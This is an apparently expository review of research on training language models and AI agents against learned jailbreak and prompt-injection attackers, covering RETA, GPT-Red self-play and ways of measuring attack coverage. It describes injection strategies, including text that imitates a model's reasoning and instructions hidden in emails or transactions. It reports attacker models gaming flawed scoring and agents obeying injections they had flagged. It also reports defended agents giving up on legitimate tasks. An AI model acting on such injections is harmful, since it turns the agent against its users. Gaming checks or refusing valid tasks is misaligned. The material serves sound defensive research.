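In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a chat model for new attacks by training an attacking model alongside it. OpenAI's GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker then used these strategies against the chat model, analyzed its own failed attempts and generated variations. The team trained the attacker on its successful attacks and trained the chat model to refuse them, adding harmless conversations to the chat model's training data to keep it useful. They completed two rounds of this process.

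The team tested the attacker on 100 harmful goals that it had not trained on and counted a goal as reached if any of eight attempts worked. Against the original defender, training raised the attacker's success rate from 55% to 73%. The first round of defence training cut the rate to 4%. The attacker then adapted and reached 9%, and a second round of defence training lowered this to 7%. That last figure comes from an attacker that had last adapted to the previous version of the defender. The reported results do not include a new attacker trained against the final version.

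The defence also changed which attacks worked. In the first round, fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest group of successful strategies, at about a quarter. In the second round their share fell below 5%, and neutral technical wording and indirect questions became the most common. The attacker moved to other strategies, but far fewer of its attacks succeeded overall.

Wang and colleagues also tested five attacks that had supplied no strategies or training data. Three of them already failed every time against the starting model, and the success rate of a fourth fell from 3.75% to 1.25%. The fifth, the only one with much room for improvement, went from 100% to 96% after the first round of training and 38% after the second. The first round almost eliminated the known attacks in the test, and after the second the defender blocked them all.

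Even the later fall to 38% is hard to interpret. The starting figure of 100% came from a fixed-rule check, while a judge model rated most of the starting model's answers safe. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in the form of the answers rather than in how harmful they were. The team compared its defender only with the starting model and one other defence, which already blocked the fifth attack every time. The team didn't compare it with a version trained on the same number of attacks chosen without regard to the defender's weaknesses, so the gain can't be credited to targeting.

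## AI agents trained against learned prompt-injection attackers

The person attacking a chat model is usually the one typing to it. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks, can also be attacked by third parties through the content it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent sorting a week's emails might find one with instructions to forward the others to a stranger. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model and tries to override the rules of the company that deployed it.

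An agent can't solve indirect prompt injection by refusing, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs the outside material to fulfill it. Researchers therefore track the attack success rate alongside how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to probe its Gemini models for weaknesses to prompt injection, because finding them by hand was slow. A developer can automate this further by training a language model to write injections and rewarding it whenever one works. This learned attacker can adapt as the target's weak points shift, so training the target against it creates a curriculum that focuses on those weak points without needing a fixed list of attacks. But if the attacker can earn its reward by repeating one trick, the reward does little to push it toward others, and its attacks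 may cover no more than a short list would.

### An attacker that settled on two templates

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They started with training data built from fixed attack templates and added injections from RL-Hammer, an existing method for training attackers. RL-Hammer's attacker writes several injections for each situation and is rewarded when the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's. They rewrote the successful attacks as demonstrations of safe behaviour and trained the model on them.

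The attacker's injections narrowed to two templates, because once a phrasing worked reliably, training made similar phrasings more likely. The model learned to resist those two patterns, but the success rate of another family of attacks, which it had not trained on, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The average attack success rate over five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of the five were the templates that the attacker had settled on, so they weren't really new to the model. Before training, those two had succeeded 27.4% and 41.9% of the time. Cutting both to zero would have lowered the average by 13.9 points, and it fell by 13.7. The average is therefore compatible with no overall improvement on the other three families.

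The training also made the agent less useful. With no attack, it completed the user's task 49.5% of the time, down from 61.9%.

The rise on the unseen family resembles the case in the invented five-attack example where practice on named attacks makes an unnamed one more successful. The rise is small, at 21 more successful attacks out of 420, and the team reports no repeat of the training. The starting figure of 25.7% was also measured before any of this training. A model trained on the fixed templates alone might have got worse too, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned attacker caused the rise.

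### Rewarding strategies that earlier attacks don't explain

RETA (Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment), the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, changes both the attacker's reward and what the agent learns to check. The attacker still earns most of its reward for successful attacks, but it earns extra for new strategies.

It is hard to decide whether an injection is new. Changing a few words produces a new string that uses the same trick. Comparing injections by meaning is better but still unreliable, since two injections can be about the same thing and mislead the agent in different ways. The team therefore compares the injections' strategies.

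1. A language model reads the new injection and writes a short explanation of how it makes the attacker's task look like part of the agent's job.
2. A program turns the explanation into a list of numbers, $x$, and approximates it as a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary of 32 known strategies.
3. A judge model reads the entries that contribute most and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection.
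4. The attacker receives a diversity reward that falls as the rating rises.

The second step solves

$$\min_{z} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - Vz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Each column of $V$ is a dictionary entry, and $z$ holds the weights of the mixture. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few entries remain. With $s$ as the judge's rating, the diversity reward is

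$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An injection that known strategies fully explain gets a rating of 5 and earns no diversity reward. A rating of 2 earns 0.75.

Every 50 training steps, the program adds the strategies behind successful injections rated 1 or 2 to an archive and rebuilds the dictionary. A new strategy therefore stops earning much extra reward once the dictionary can explain it, and the attacker has to find different ones. The dictionary acts as a threat taxonomy that grows during training, but it starts from a handful of fixed attack families and can't include a strategy the attacker never tries. It also depends on language models to recognise when two attacks use the same strategy.

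The team tested the diversity reward by training one attacker with it and one without. It divided each run into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested that defender on an unseen attack family called ChatInject. It also scored how familiar the attacks were, from 0 to 1, using a separate, fixed dictionary of earlier strategies.

| Attacker's training | Familiarity, first to last phase | ChatInject success, first to last phase |
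|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 0.80 to 0.86 | 20% to 25% |
| With diversity reward | 0.78 to 0.66 | 50% to 20% |

The reward clearly kept the attacker moving away from familiar strategies, but its benefit to the defender is less certain. The two runs ended only 5 points apart, and much of the second run's improvement came from its unusually weak start.

### Checking actions against the user's task

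Many defences try to recognise text that looks like an injection, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until the defence fails. The attacker can't reword the user's request, so RETA trains the agent to check against that request in writing before it acts. The agent must point out anything in the latest material that tries to divert it from the user's task and confirm that its planned action follows from that task alone.

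Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent bank transactions, and one transaction's description contains an instruction to change who receives a regular payment. Summarising transactions never requires changing a payment, so the action should fail the second check however the attacker words the instruction. If agents could apply this check reliably, new kinds of wording and gaps in the training attacks would matter much less.

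The model first learns the format from demonstrations, then practises on the attacks collected earlier. It receives separate rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and writing sound checks. The first two rewards carry more weight because sound checks don't help if the agent still carries out the attacker's task.

### Results under six adaptive attacks

He and colleagues tested RETA with adaptive attacks, which revise an injection after seeing how the defended agent responds. Earlier defences had done badly against such attacks. For each of seven earlier defences, the team compared the most successful fixed template with the most successful adaptive attack. On average, the template worked 21.7% of the time and the adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of this gap comes from the choice of test cases. The templates ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that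 the team had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. But this selection can't explain results like PIGuard's. PIGuard, a filter, let through at most 5.7% of injections from any template but 50% from one adaptive attack.

The table shows attack success rates on Qwen3-4B. MetaSecAlign is an earlier defence that trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material. The first three attacks search for effective wording, and the other three train an attacking model for each case.

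| Adaptive attack | No defence | MetaSecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 25.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Strategy | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Genetic Search | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoInject | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer | 17.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| PISmith | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Average | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |

Each of the six attacks ran on 40 cases, so 2.5% is a single case. In total, 7 of the 240 attempts succeeded against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign. The gap was much smaller on the team's other model, Llama-3.1-8B, where 9 attempts succeeded against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign. RETA's lead there came entirely from Genetic Search, which succeeded 2 times against RETA and 8 times against MetaSecAlign. The other five attacks succeeded 7 times against RETA and 4 times against MetaSecAlign.

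On Qwen3-4B, RETA also completed the user's task under attack less often than MetaSecAlign did (55.8% of cases compared with 69.2%). The team inspected the failures and found agents that had treated everything they retrieved as unsafe and given up on the user's task, even when the task required that information. In some of the successful attacks, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy, then carried it out anyway.

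RETA's training tasks came from shopping, software and daily life, while the main tests used banking, travel, office work and a messaging service, so the agent had to apply its checks in unfamiliar settings. On two outside collections of fixed attacks, RETA cut MetaSecAlign's attack success rates from 16.2% to 9.1% and from 4.2% to 0.1%. These results are good evidence of transfer to new tasks and tools, but weaker evidence of transfer to new attacks, because three of the five attack families in the first collection were among those the learned attacker had started from.

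The six adaptive attackers were fairly weak by current standards. The three that trained an attacking model used small open models and 80 to 260 queries per case. All six worked within a single session, so the tests did not cover an attacker who plants something in an agent's memory and exploits it days later.

### Which part of the remedy helped

The experiments only partly separate the effect of diverse attacks from the effect of checking actions against the user's task. The table lists the relevant runs on Qwen3-4B.

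| Training | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of Genetic Search | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Learned attacks without diversity reward | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Same attacks, with task check | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Diverse attacks, without task check | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full method | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

The clearest comparison shows that the task check helped even when the training attacks were narrow. Adding the check to training on the collapsed attacker's output cut the success of fixed attacks by more than three quarters and recovered some of the lost usefulness. It also reduced Genetic Search's successes from 16 cases out of 40 to 11.

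The value of diverse attacks is harder to isolate. The run with diverse attacks and no task check did better against Genetic Search than the run with collapsed attacks and the check, but the defenders' training may have differed in other ways. The last step to the full method added the task check and the separate rewards for safety and usefulness at the same time. The comparison lacks a run of the full method with an attacker rewarded only for success, which would show how much the diversity reward matters.

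The published results on the fixed attacks are identical for the run with the task check and the run with diverse attacks. In both, 4.19% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 51.2% of the users' tasks. Their other results differ. Two separately trained models would rarely agree so exactly, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.

### GPT-Red's self-play loop

OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model of the same name, which the company built to test its models and generate training material for them. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

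The attacker and the models it attacks, the defenders, learn together through self-play. One round goes as follows.

1. The program picks a defender, a task for it, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker receives a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and some limited information, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft.
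4. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the injection, and the defender continues its task.
6. The attacker earns reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns reward if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.
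7. Both models learn from the outcome.

Like RETA's reward for usefulness, the defenders' reward matters because a defender that stopped working at the first sign of an attack would receive none.

The team built the tasks from exercises it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, opening one part of each to the attacker. The attacks could therefore cover web browsing, email, calendars, programming and many other tools without anyone writing a safety exercise for each. The attacker could also use pictures, for example by placing instructions in an image that the agent retrieves.

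In a smaller trial of self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with simple attacks and developed more complex ones only later in training. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that did not learn, including one that could test and revise its attacks. The defender that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out direct injections. This is the team's best evidence that a learning attacker makes a better curriculum than a fixed one, although most of the attacks used to measure robustness also came from OpenAI's attacking models.

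A learned attacker can also earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In one exercise, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used such ambiguities. Similarly, the designer in PAIRED learned to earn reward from easy race tracks. A defender that trains on these attacks learns about the checker but very little about security.

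### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, much as RL-Hammer's attacker did. The same problem appeared when only the attacker learned. The attacker became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others.

OpenAI responded by training the attacker against many defenders at once, including some that were very robust to particular types of attack. An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose three defenders each have a different weak spot. The trick that targets a defender's weak spot works 90% of the time, and any other trick works 10% of the time. An attacker trained against one defender can repeat a single trick and succeed 90% of the time. Against all three, repeating one trick works only 37% of the time on average. An attacker that first finds out which trick works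 can get back to 90%, so training now rewards probing for weak spots.

He and colleagues reward the attacker directly for unfamiliar strategies, whereas OpenAI changes the opponents so that the attacker needs variety to succeed. OpenAI's method needs no dictionary or judge of novelty, but it encourages variety only where the defenders differ. If one trick worked on every defender, the attacker could still come to use only that trick. If every defender resisted a trick that would work on some future model, training would not reward the attacker for keeping it. All the defenders that Wallace and colleagues describe are OpenAI models, which probably share some strengths and weaknesses.

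To check for variety, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had tailored them to their targets rather than collapsing onto one attack that works everywhere. The test doesn't show how many different strategies the attacker found, because two attacks can use the same trick with details fitted to different models. KataGo's ring attackers similarly reused one trick, changing the shape of the ring to beat each repaired network.

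Self-play found at least one kind of attack that was new to the team. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. An outside team independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time. The learned attacker thus added a threat that an earlier list would probably have left out. The attack could also threaten defences such as RETA, which rely on the agent's written reasoning.

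GPT-Red was also a strong attacker outside its training exercises. The team tested it on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to attack AI agents. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of its lead came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without any attack training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

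Wallace and colleagues caution that these results don't mean GPT-Red is better than people at every kind of attack. Humans may come up with scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never generates.

### Tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections in training GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026, and held back three kinds of material to test it.

- The team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing.
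- In each broad area of use, such as web search, the team left one dataset of tasks out of training.
- The team left out agentic coding altogether. In these tasks, the model works on software with access to files and other tools.

GPT-5.6's robustness on this material rose above 50% during training and reached 89% on the part it defended best. Wallace and colleagues don't give a separate figure for agentic coding, so its result could be anywhere between 50% and 89%.

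Training on the weaker half reverses the usual weakness-driven curriculum. It made the test harder and probably made the training less effective. The figures also come from attacks that had already succeeded, so a typical attacker would do worse than they suggest. A perfect score was not always possible because some test cases were ambiguous or mislabeled.

The test on the stronger half shows that training on weak attacks can help a model resist stronger ones. But GPT-Red wrote both halves, and a strong attack may be a refined version of a weak one. The test is a demanding check on new examples, but it can't show how GPT-5.6 would handle a strategy that GPT-Red never uses.

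The agentic coding test goes further, because GPT-5.6 had no injection practice in that domain. Resisting even half of the attacks there suggests that it had learned something more general than which emails and web pages to distrust. But the attacks probably also came from GPT-Red, since the team mentions no other source. If so, the model faced a familiar attacker in a new setting, which is closer to a new-combination test than to an unnamed-category test, in the terms used for role-play and translation attacks.

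The team also let GPT-Red attack the finished GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, where it could test its injections on the model and revise them. GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3 and was now below 4% per attempt. This is a stronger result than resisting a stored set of attacks, because the attacker could adapt. Still, if each attempt had a 4% chance and the attempts were independent, about a third of attackers would succeed within ten tries. OpenAI notes that the test leaves out the other safeguards around its products, which would make real attacks harder.

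Resistance to direct injections improved the most. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections still work. But by then these attacks were a known category, and GPT-5.6 had trained on the output of the model that wrote them.

None of these tests isolates GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI didn't report on a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and a more capable model may be better at spotting injections anyway. Comparing it with more recent models doesn't solve the problem, because they were trained with earlier versions of GPT-Red. That practice began with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement, but with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues.

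OpenAI also says that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for either claim. The missing refusal figures matter because over-refusal was the main drawback when Gupta and colleagues trained chat models on hard jailbreaks. The defenders' reward for finishing the user's task should at least discourage over-refusal.

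### Attacks written by people

Human-written attacks provide a check that doesn't depend on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. Wallace and colleagues ran the attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6. The automatic scoring recorded one success, but human reviewers found that this was an error, so GPT-5.6 resisted them all. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a collection of direct injections from an online game.

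The competition result is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than GPT-Red's style, because people wrote the attacks independently of its training. The evidence is limited, though, because human attackers had succeeded against the older model in only 13% of the scenarios, which left less room for improvement than GPT-Red's 84% might suggest. The attacks were also a fixed set written for earlier models, so they don't test how GPT-5.6 handles attackers who adapt to it, and KataGo's repairs had stopped known attackers but not adapted ones.

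The published tests therefore include human attacks that were not adapted to GPT-5.6, and adapted attacks from GPT-Red, the model that supplied training data for GPT-5.6. A harder test would give skilled people, or an attacker trained without GPT-Red's data, unlimited time to attack the finished model.

Such attackers could also use methods that the rules of the self-play exercises don't allow. In a given task, GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a small set of ordinary files. Self-play would therefore never generate an attack that spreads its instructions over several unrelated web pages, each harmless on its own. Other kinds of attack are allowed but rare in training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks.

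## How to measure what a curriculum leaves uncovered

Any weakness-driven curriculum raises the same doubts that remained after OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. Developers can reduce these doubts with five measurements, though each can mislead. They can leave a category out of training, compare the results with those from untargeted data, train a new attacker, count the kinds of attack that work, and estimate how many failures belong to kinds nobody has seen.

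### Leaving a whole category out of training

The most direct way to imitate an unnamed category is to remove a known one from training and test on it. An early large test of this kind came from image recognition, where small changes to a photograph can make a network label it wrongly. The usual defence, adversarial training, searches for changes that mislead the current network and trains it on the altered images. This is a weakness-driven curriculum, though it usually covers only one kind of attack.

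Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks in this way and proposed testing defences on six attacks left out of training. These included artificial snow, fog and elastic warping, each optimised to mislead the network. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the team divided a network's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, then multiplied by 100. If a network labels 30% of snowy images correctly and the best accuracy from training on snow is 60%, the network scores 50.

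The table shows networks trained on the most common attack, which can change each pixel's colour values by up to a set amount on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change in training | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six held-out attacks | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
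| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Mild training helped against every kind of attack on average. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the trained attack by 17 points but lowered the average on held-out attacks by 5. A developer who tested only on the trained attack would have chosen the limit of 16.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks began to fit the trained attack at the expense of others. The step from 4 to 16 is weak evidence for this, because accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by the same proportion as the held-out average, about 11%. The step from 16 to 32 is stronger evidence, because the held-out average fell by 15% and ordinary accuracy by only 5%.

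Adding a second attack to training barely helped. Networks trained on an attack that limits the total change to an image averaged 50.7 on the held-out attacks. Training on both attacks raised that average only to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Networks trained directly on each held-out attack scored above 80 on it, so most of the gap between indirect and direct training remained.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a larger version of the test under the same title, with eight main attacks and eleven more that developers could use to adjust their defences. An ordinary network labelled 1.6% of attacked images correctly, and the better of two kinds of adversarial training raised this to 13.9%. That training raised accuracy from 0 to 39.7% under an attack based on image compression, which accounted for 40% of the total improvement, but only from 0 to 0.3% under one that overlays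 coloured shapes. An average over held-out categories can therefore hide a category where the model still fails almost every time, and an attacker would choose that category.

Some networks without adversarial training did better. DINOv2, a much larger network trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images, reached 27.7%. The comparison doesn't control for size or computation, but it suggests that broad training can protect better against unlisted attacks than training on a listed one.

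The same kind of scoring can express how far training carries over. Let $a$ be an attack's success rate before training, $b$ its rate after training on every category, and $h$ its rate after training on every category except its own. The share of the benefit that carries over is

$$\frac{a-h}{a-b}.$$

The unnamed attack works on the invented chat model 30% of the time. Suppose direct practice would lower that to 8%. If training on the other four kinds lowers it to 15%, the share is (30 − 15)/(30 − 8) = 15/22, or 68%. If the rate stays at 30%, the share is zero, and if it rises to 35%, the share is -23%.

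Negative values do occur with language models. RETA found one for one unseen family of injections after training an agent on the output of its collapsed attacker. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic, in which training models to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in.

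A held-out test can make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack is weak. Kang and colleagues found that one network seemed to resist elastic warping until they increased the distortion. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) therefore recommends testing a wide range of distortion sizes.

Some of the removed category may also remain in training. Damianakis and Psounis report that a typical hand-written injection combines three techniques from two broad classes. Removing every attack labelled "role-play" would therefore leave any role-play in attacks with other labels.

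Even a clean test evaluates the training recipe rather than the final model, because the developer will normally add the missing category back to the training before release. To cover the whole list, the developer has to repeat the training for each category. The results indicate how well training on some listed categories carries over to others on the list, but an attack outside the list may resemble those categories much less.

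### Comparing with the same amount of untargeted data

Leaving a category out of training can show that training carries over to it, but not that targeting the model's weaknesses caused this. To test whether it did, developers need a control group trained on an equal amount of data collected without regard to those weaknesses.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran such a comparison as a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They asked paid workers to read the opening of a Wikipedia article and write five questions that a language model could answer by picking out words from the text. Some workers tried to fool a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions with no model involved. Workers earned a bonus each time they fooled the model.

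The team then built three training sets. If three of the five questions about an article had fooled BERT, the first set received those three. The second received three random questions from the BERT group, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third received three random questions from workers who had faced no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions, with the same number from each article, so differences in subject or quantity couldn't explain the results.

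The table shows how often RoBERTa, another language model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test questions | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP, also built adversarially | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
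| NewsQA, on news articles | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA, on trivia | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| BioASQ, on biomedicine | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most other tests. Training BERT itself on untargeted questions gave significantly better results than training it on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 percentage points on six of them. Testing only on adversarial questions would have made the adversarial data look clearly better.

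This may be because BERT was good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In the validation set, 148 of the questions written with no model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions that required reasoning about numbers became more common. Searching for BERT's weaknesses had shifted the data towards a few kinds of question.

Keeping only the successful attempts usually made results worse on both the adversarial and ordinary tests. By contrast, in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of hard and random jailbreaks, selecting hard ones usually reduced attacks more than selecting random ones. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of the new questions and 23,100 ordinary ones. With this mixture, targeted data matched untargeted data on more of the outside datasets but still did worse on many. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one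 round of questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if workers kept searching for the weaknesses of each retrained model.

A comparison with a control group is more reliable when the groups are closely matched. Groups with equal numbers of examples can still differ in payment and computation, since successful adversarial questions earned a bonus and a curriculum needs extra computation to score its cases. The control also has to be a fair baseline, unlike the sparse random mazes in PAIRED's first comparison. Even when the groups match perfectly, a test can detect a loss only if it includes the kinds of case where the loss occurs. Kaushik and colleagues would have missed most of the loss they found without their 12 outside datasets.

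### Training a fresh attacker and reporting its budget

A held-out category is usually a fixed set of attacks, and a model can resist all of them while remaining vulnerable to slight variants. Damianakis and Psounis give SecAlign as an example. Its developers trained a model on two simple types of injection and reported that it also resisted stronger types it hadn't seen, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but once attackers could adapt, they succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

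Testing the trained model against a new attacker can show what the curriculum left uncovered, as Go researchers did with each patched version of KataGo. The attacker's success rate means little without the number of attempts it made. Suppose each attempt on one model has a 2% chance of success on every task, while on another model attacks always succeed on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. Both models have a 2% attack success rate after one attempt per task. After 100 independent attempts per task, the attacker has broken 87% of the first model's tasks but still only 2% of the second's.

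Damianakis and Psounis's own attacker, AutoPI, shows how much the number of attempts can matter. They attacked an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B in 949 scenarios, each pairing a user's request with a harmful goal. A standard injection, tried once, worked in 10.4% of the scenarios. AutoPI, with several hundred attempts per scenario, worked in more than 70%.

Attackers allowed the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of compute. Including training, one AutoPI attempt took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival attackers, so Damianakis and Psounis compared success rates at equal compute. Training steps can also be a misleading measure of compute. The atari attacker of Tseng and colleagues trained for 45% more steps than the original ring attacker but used 37% fewer GPU-days.

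Researchers also need to tune the attacker to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning, using one attacker with 432 different settings. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. Earlier studies had tried as few as 30 settings, so some of the robustness they reported may have come from poorly tuned attackers. The paper summarises its results with conditional value at risk, which Rutherford and colleagues used for their robots' worst levels.

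A general attacker with a large budget can still miss an effective technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It resisted the attacks in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, making the injected text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also have used this technique but hadn't searched it thoroughly enough, so its 40% success rate was only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

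### Counting the kinds of attack that work

A success rate also doesn't show whether an attacker has found many weaknesses or exploited one repeatedly. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports both the success rate and the number of different vulnerabilities. ASPIRE, an automated system that looks for prompt injections in AI agents, counts each combination of harmful consequence, method of persuasion and injection location as one vulnerability. For example, an unauthorised email triggered by a fake action item in a calendar entry counts as one vulnerability, even if the action item is reworded ten times.

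Two language-model "experts" propose the tests. One explores by searching for consequences and places that no successful test has yet covered, while the other exploits by repairing near misses and extending attacks that already work. He, Mitra and colleagues ran each expert alone and then both together.

| Search | Successful tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
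| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiting search had a higher success rate than the other single-expert version but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. A developer who trained an agent on its output would have had many working attacks, but of only a few kinds. The design exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the exploiting expert could only refine ideas from ASPIRE's initial survey of the agent.

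The two measures can also rank defences differently. The table shows three defences for an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Spotlighting marks outside content as untrusted, MELON reruns the task with the user's request masked to find actions that don't depend on that request, and PIGuard filters out suspected injections. The success rates come from two sets of simulated workplaces and services.

| Defence | Success on AgentDojo | Success on AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
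|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. Each of ASPIRE's six persuasion methods still worked in at least one case under every defence.

These success rates depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to choose. Three other automated attackers succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the undefended agent. The published methods among them could change only the injected text, while ASPIRE also chose the user's request. Part of ASPIRE's advantage may come from finding requests that make an injection easy.

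A plain count treats a weakness that turned up once like one that turned up fifty times. He, Mitra and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the finds are spread over $K$ categories. If $p_k$ is the share in category $k$, the evenness is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

Evenness is 1 when all shares are equal and close to 0 when one category dominates. An attacker with 25 finds in each of four categories scores 1, while one with a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.12, even though both covered all four. In ASPIRE's runs, evenness across consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacking model. It was only 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is a sign of mode collapse.

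Damianakis and Psounis count the kinds of injection that succeed, using a published list so that researchers can compare attackers. The list, PIAtlas, groups injections into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer types, based on how their text is constructed. Technique coverage is the fraction of entries at a given level with at least one successful attack. When each attacker had a large budget against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered over 90% of the techniques, and no other attacker tested covered more than 65%. However, an attacker trained in advance broke more scenarios than AutoPI at equal cost.

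AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it works through PIAtlas entry by entry. Damianakis and Psounis label all successful injections by their text alone, whatever the attacker intended. They compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, because more successes tend to reach more categories. They also measure differences in meaning without using PIAtlas. These checks reduce the bias but don't fill gaps in PIAtlas, which covers how the text is built, not where the attacker puts it. AutoPI also doesn't try strings optimised by a program or disturbances hidden in images and sound. An attacker could reach 100% coverage without trying any of these.

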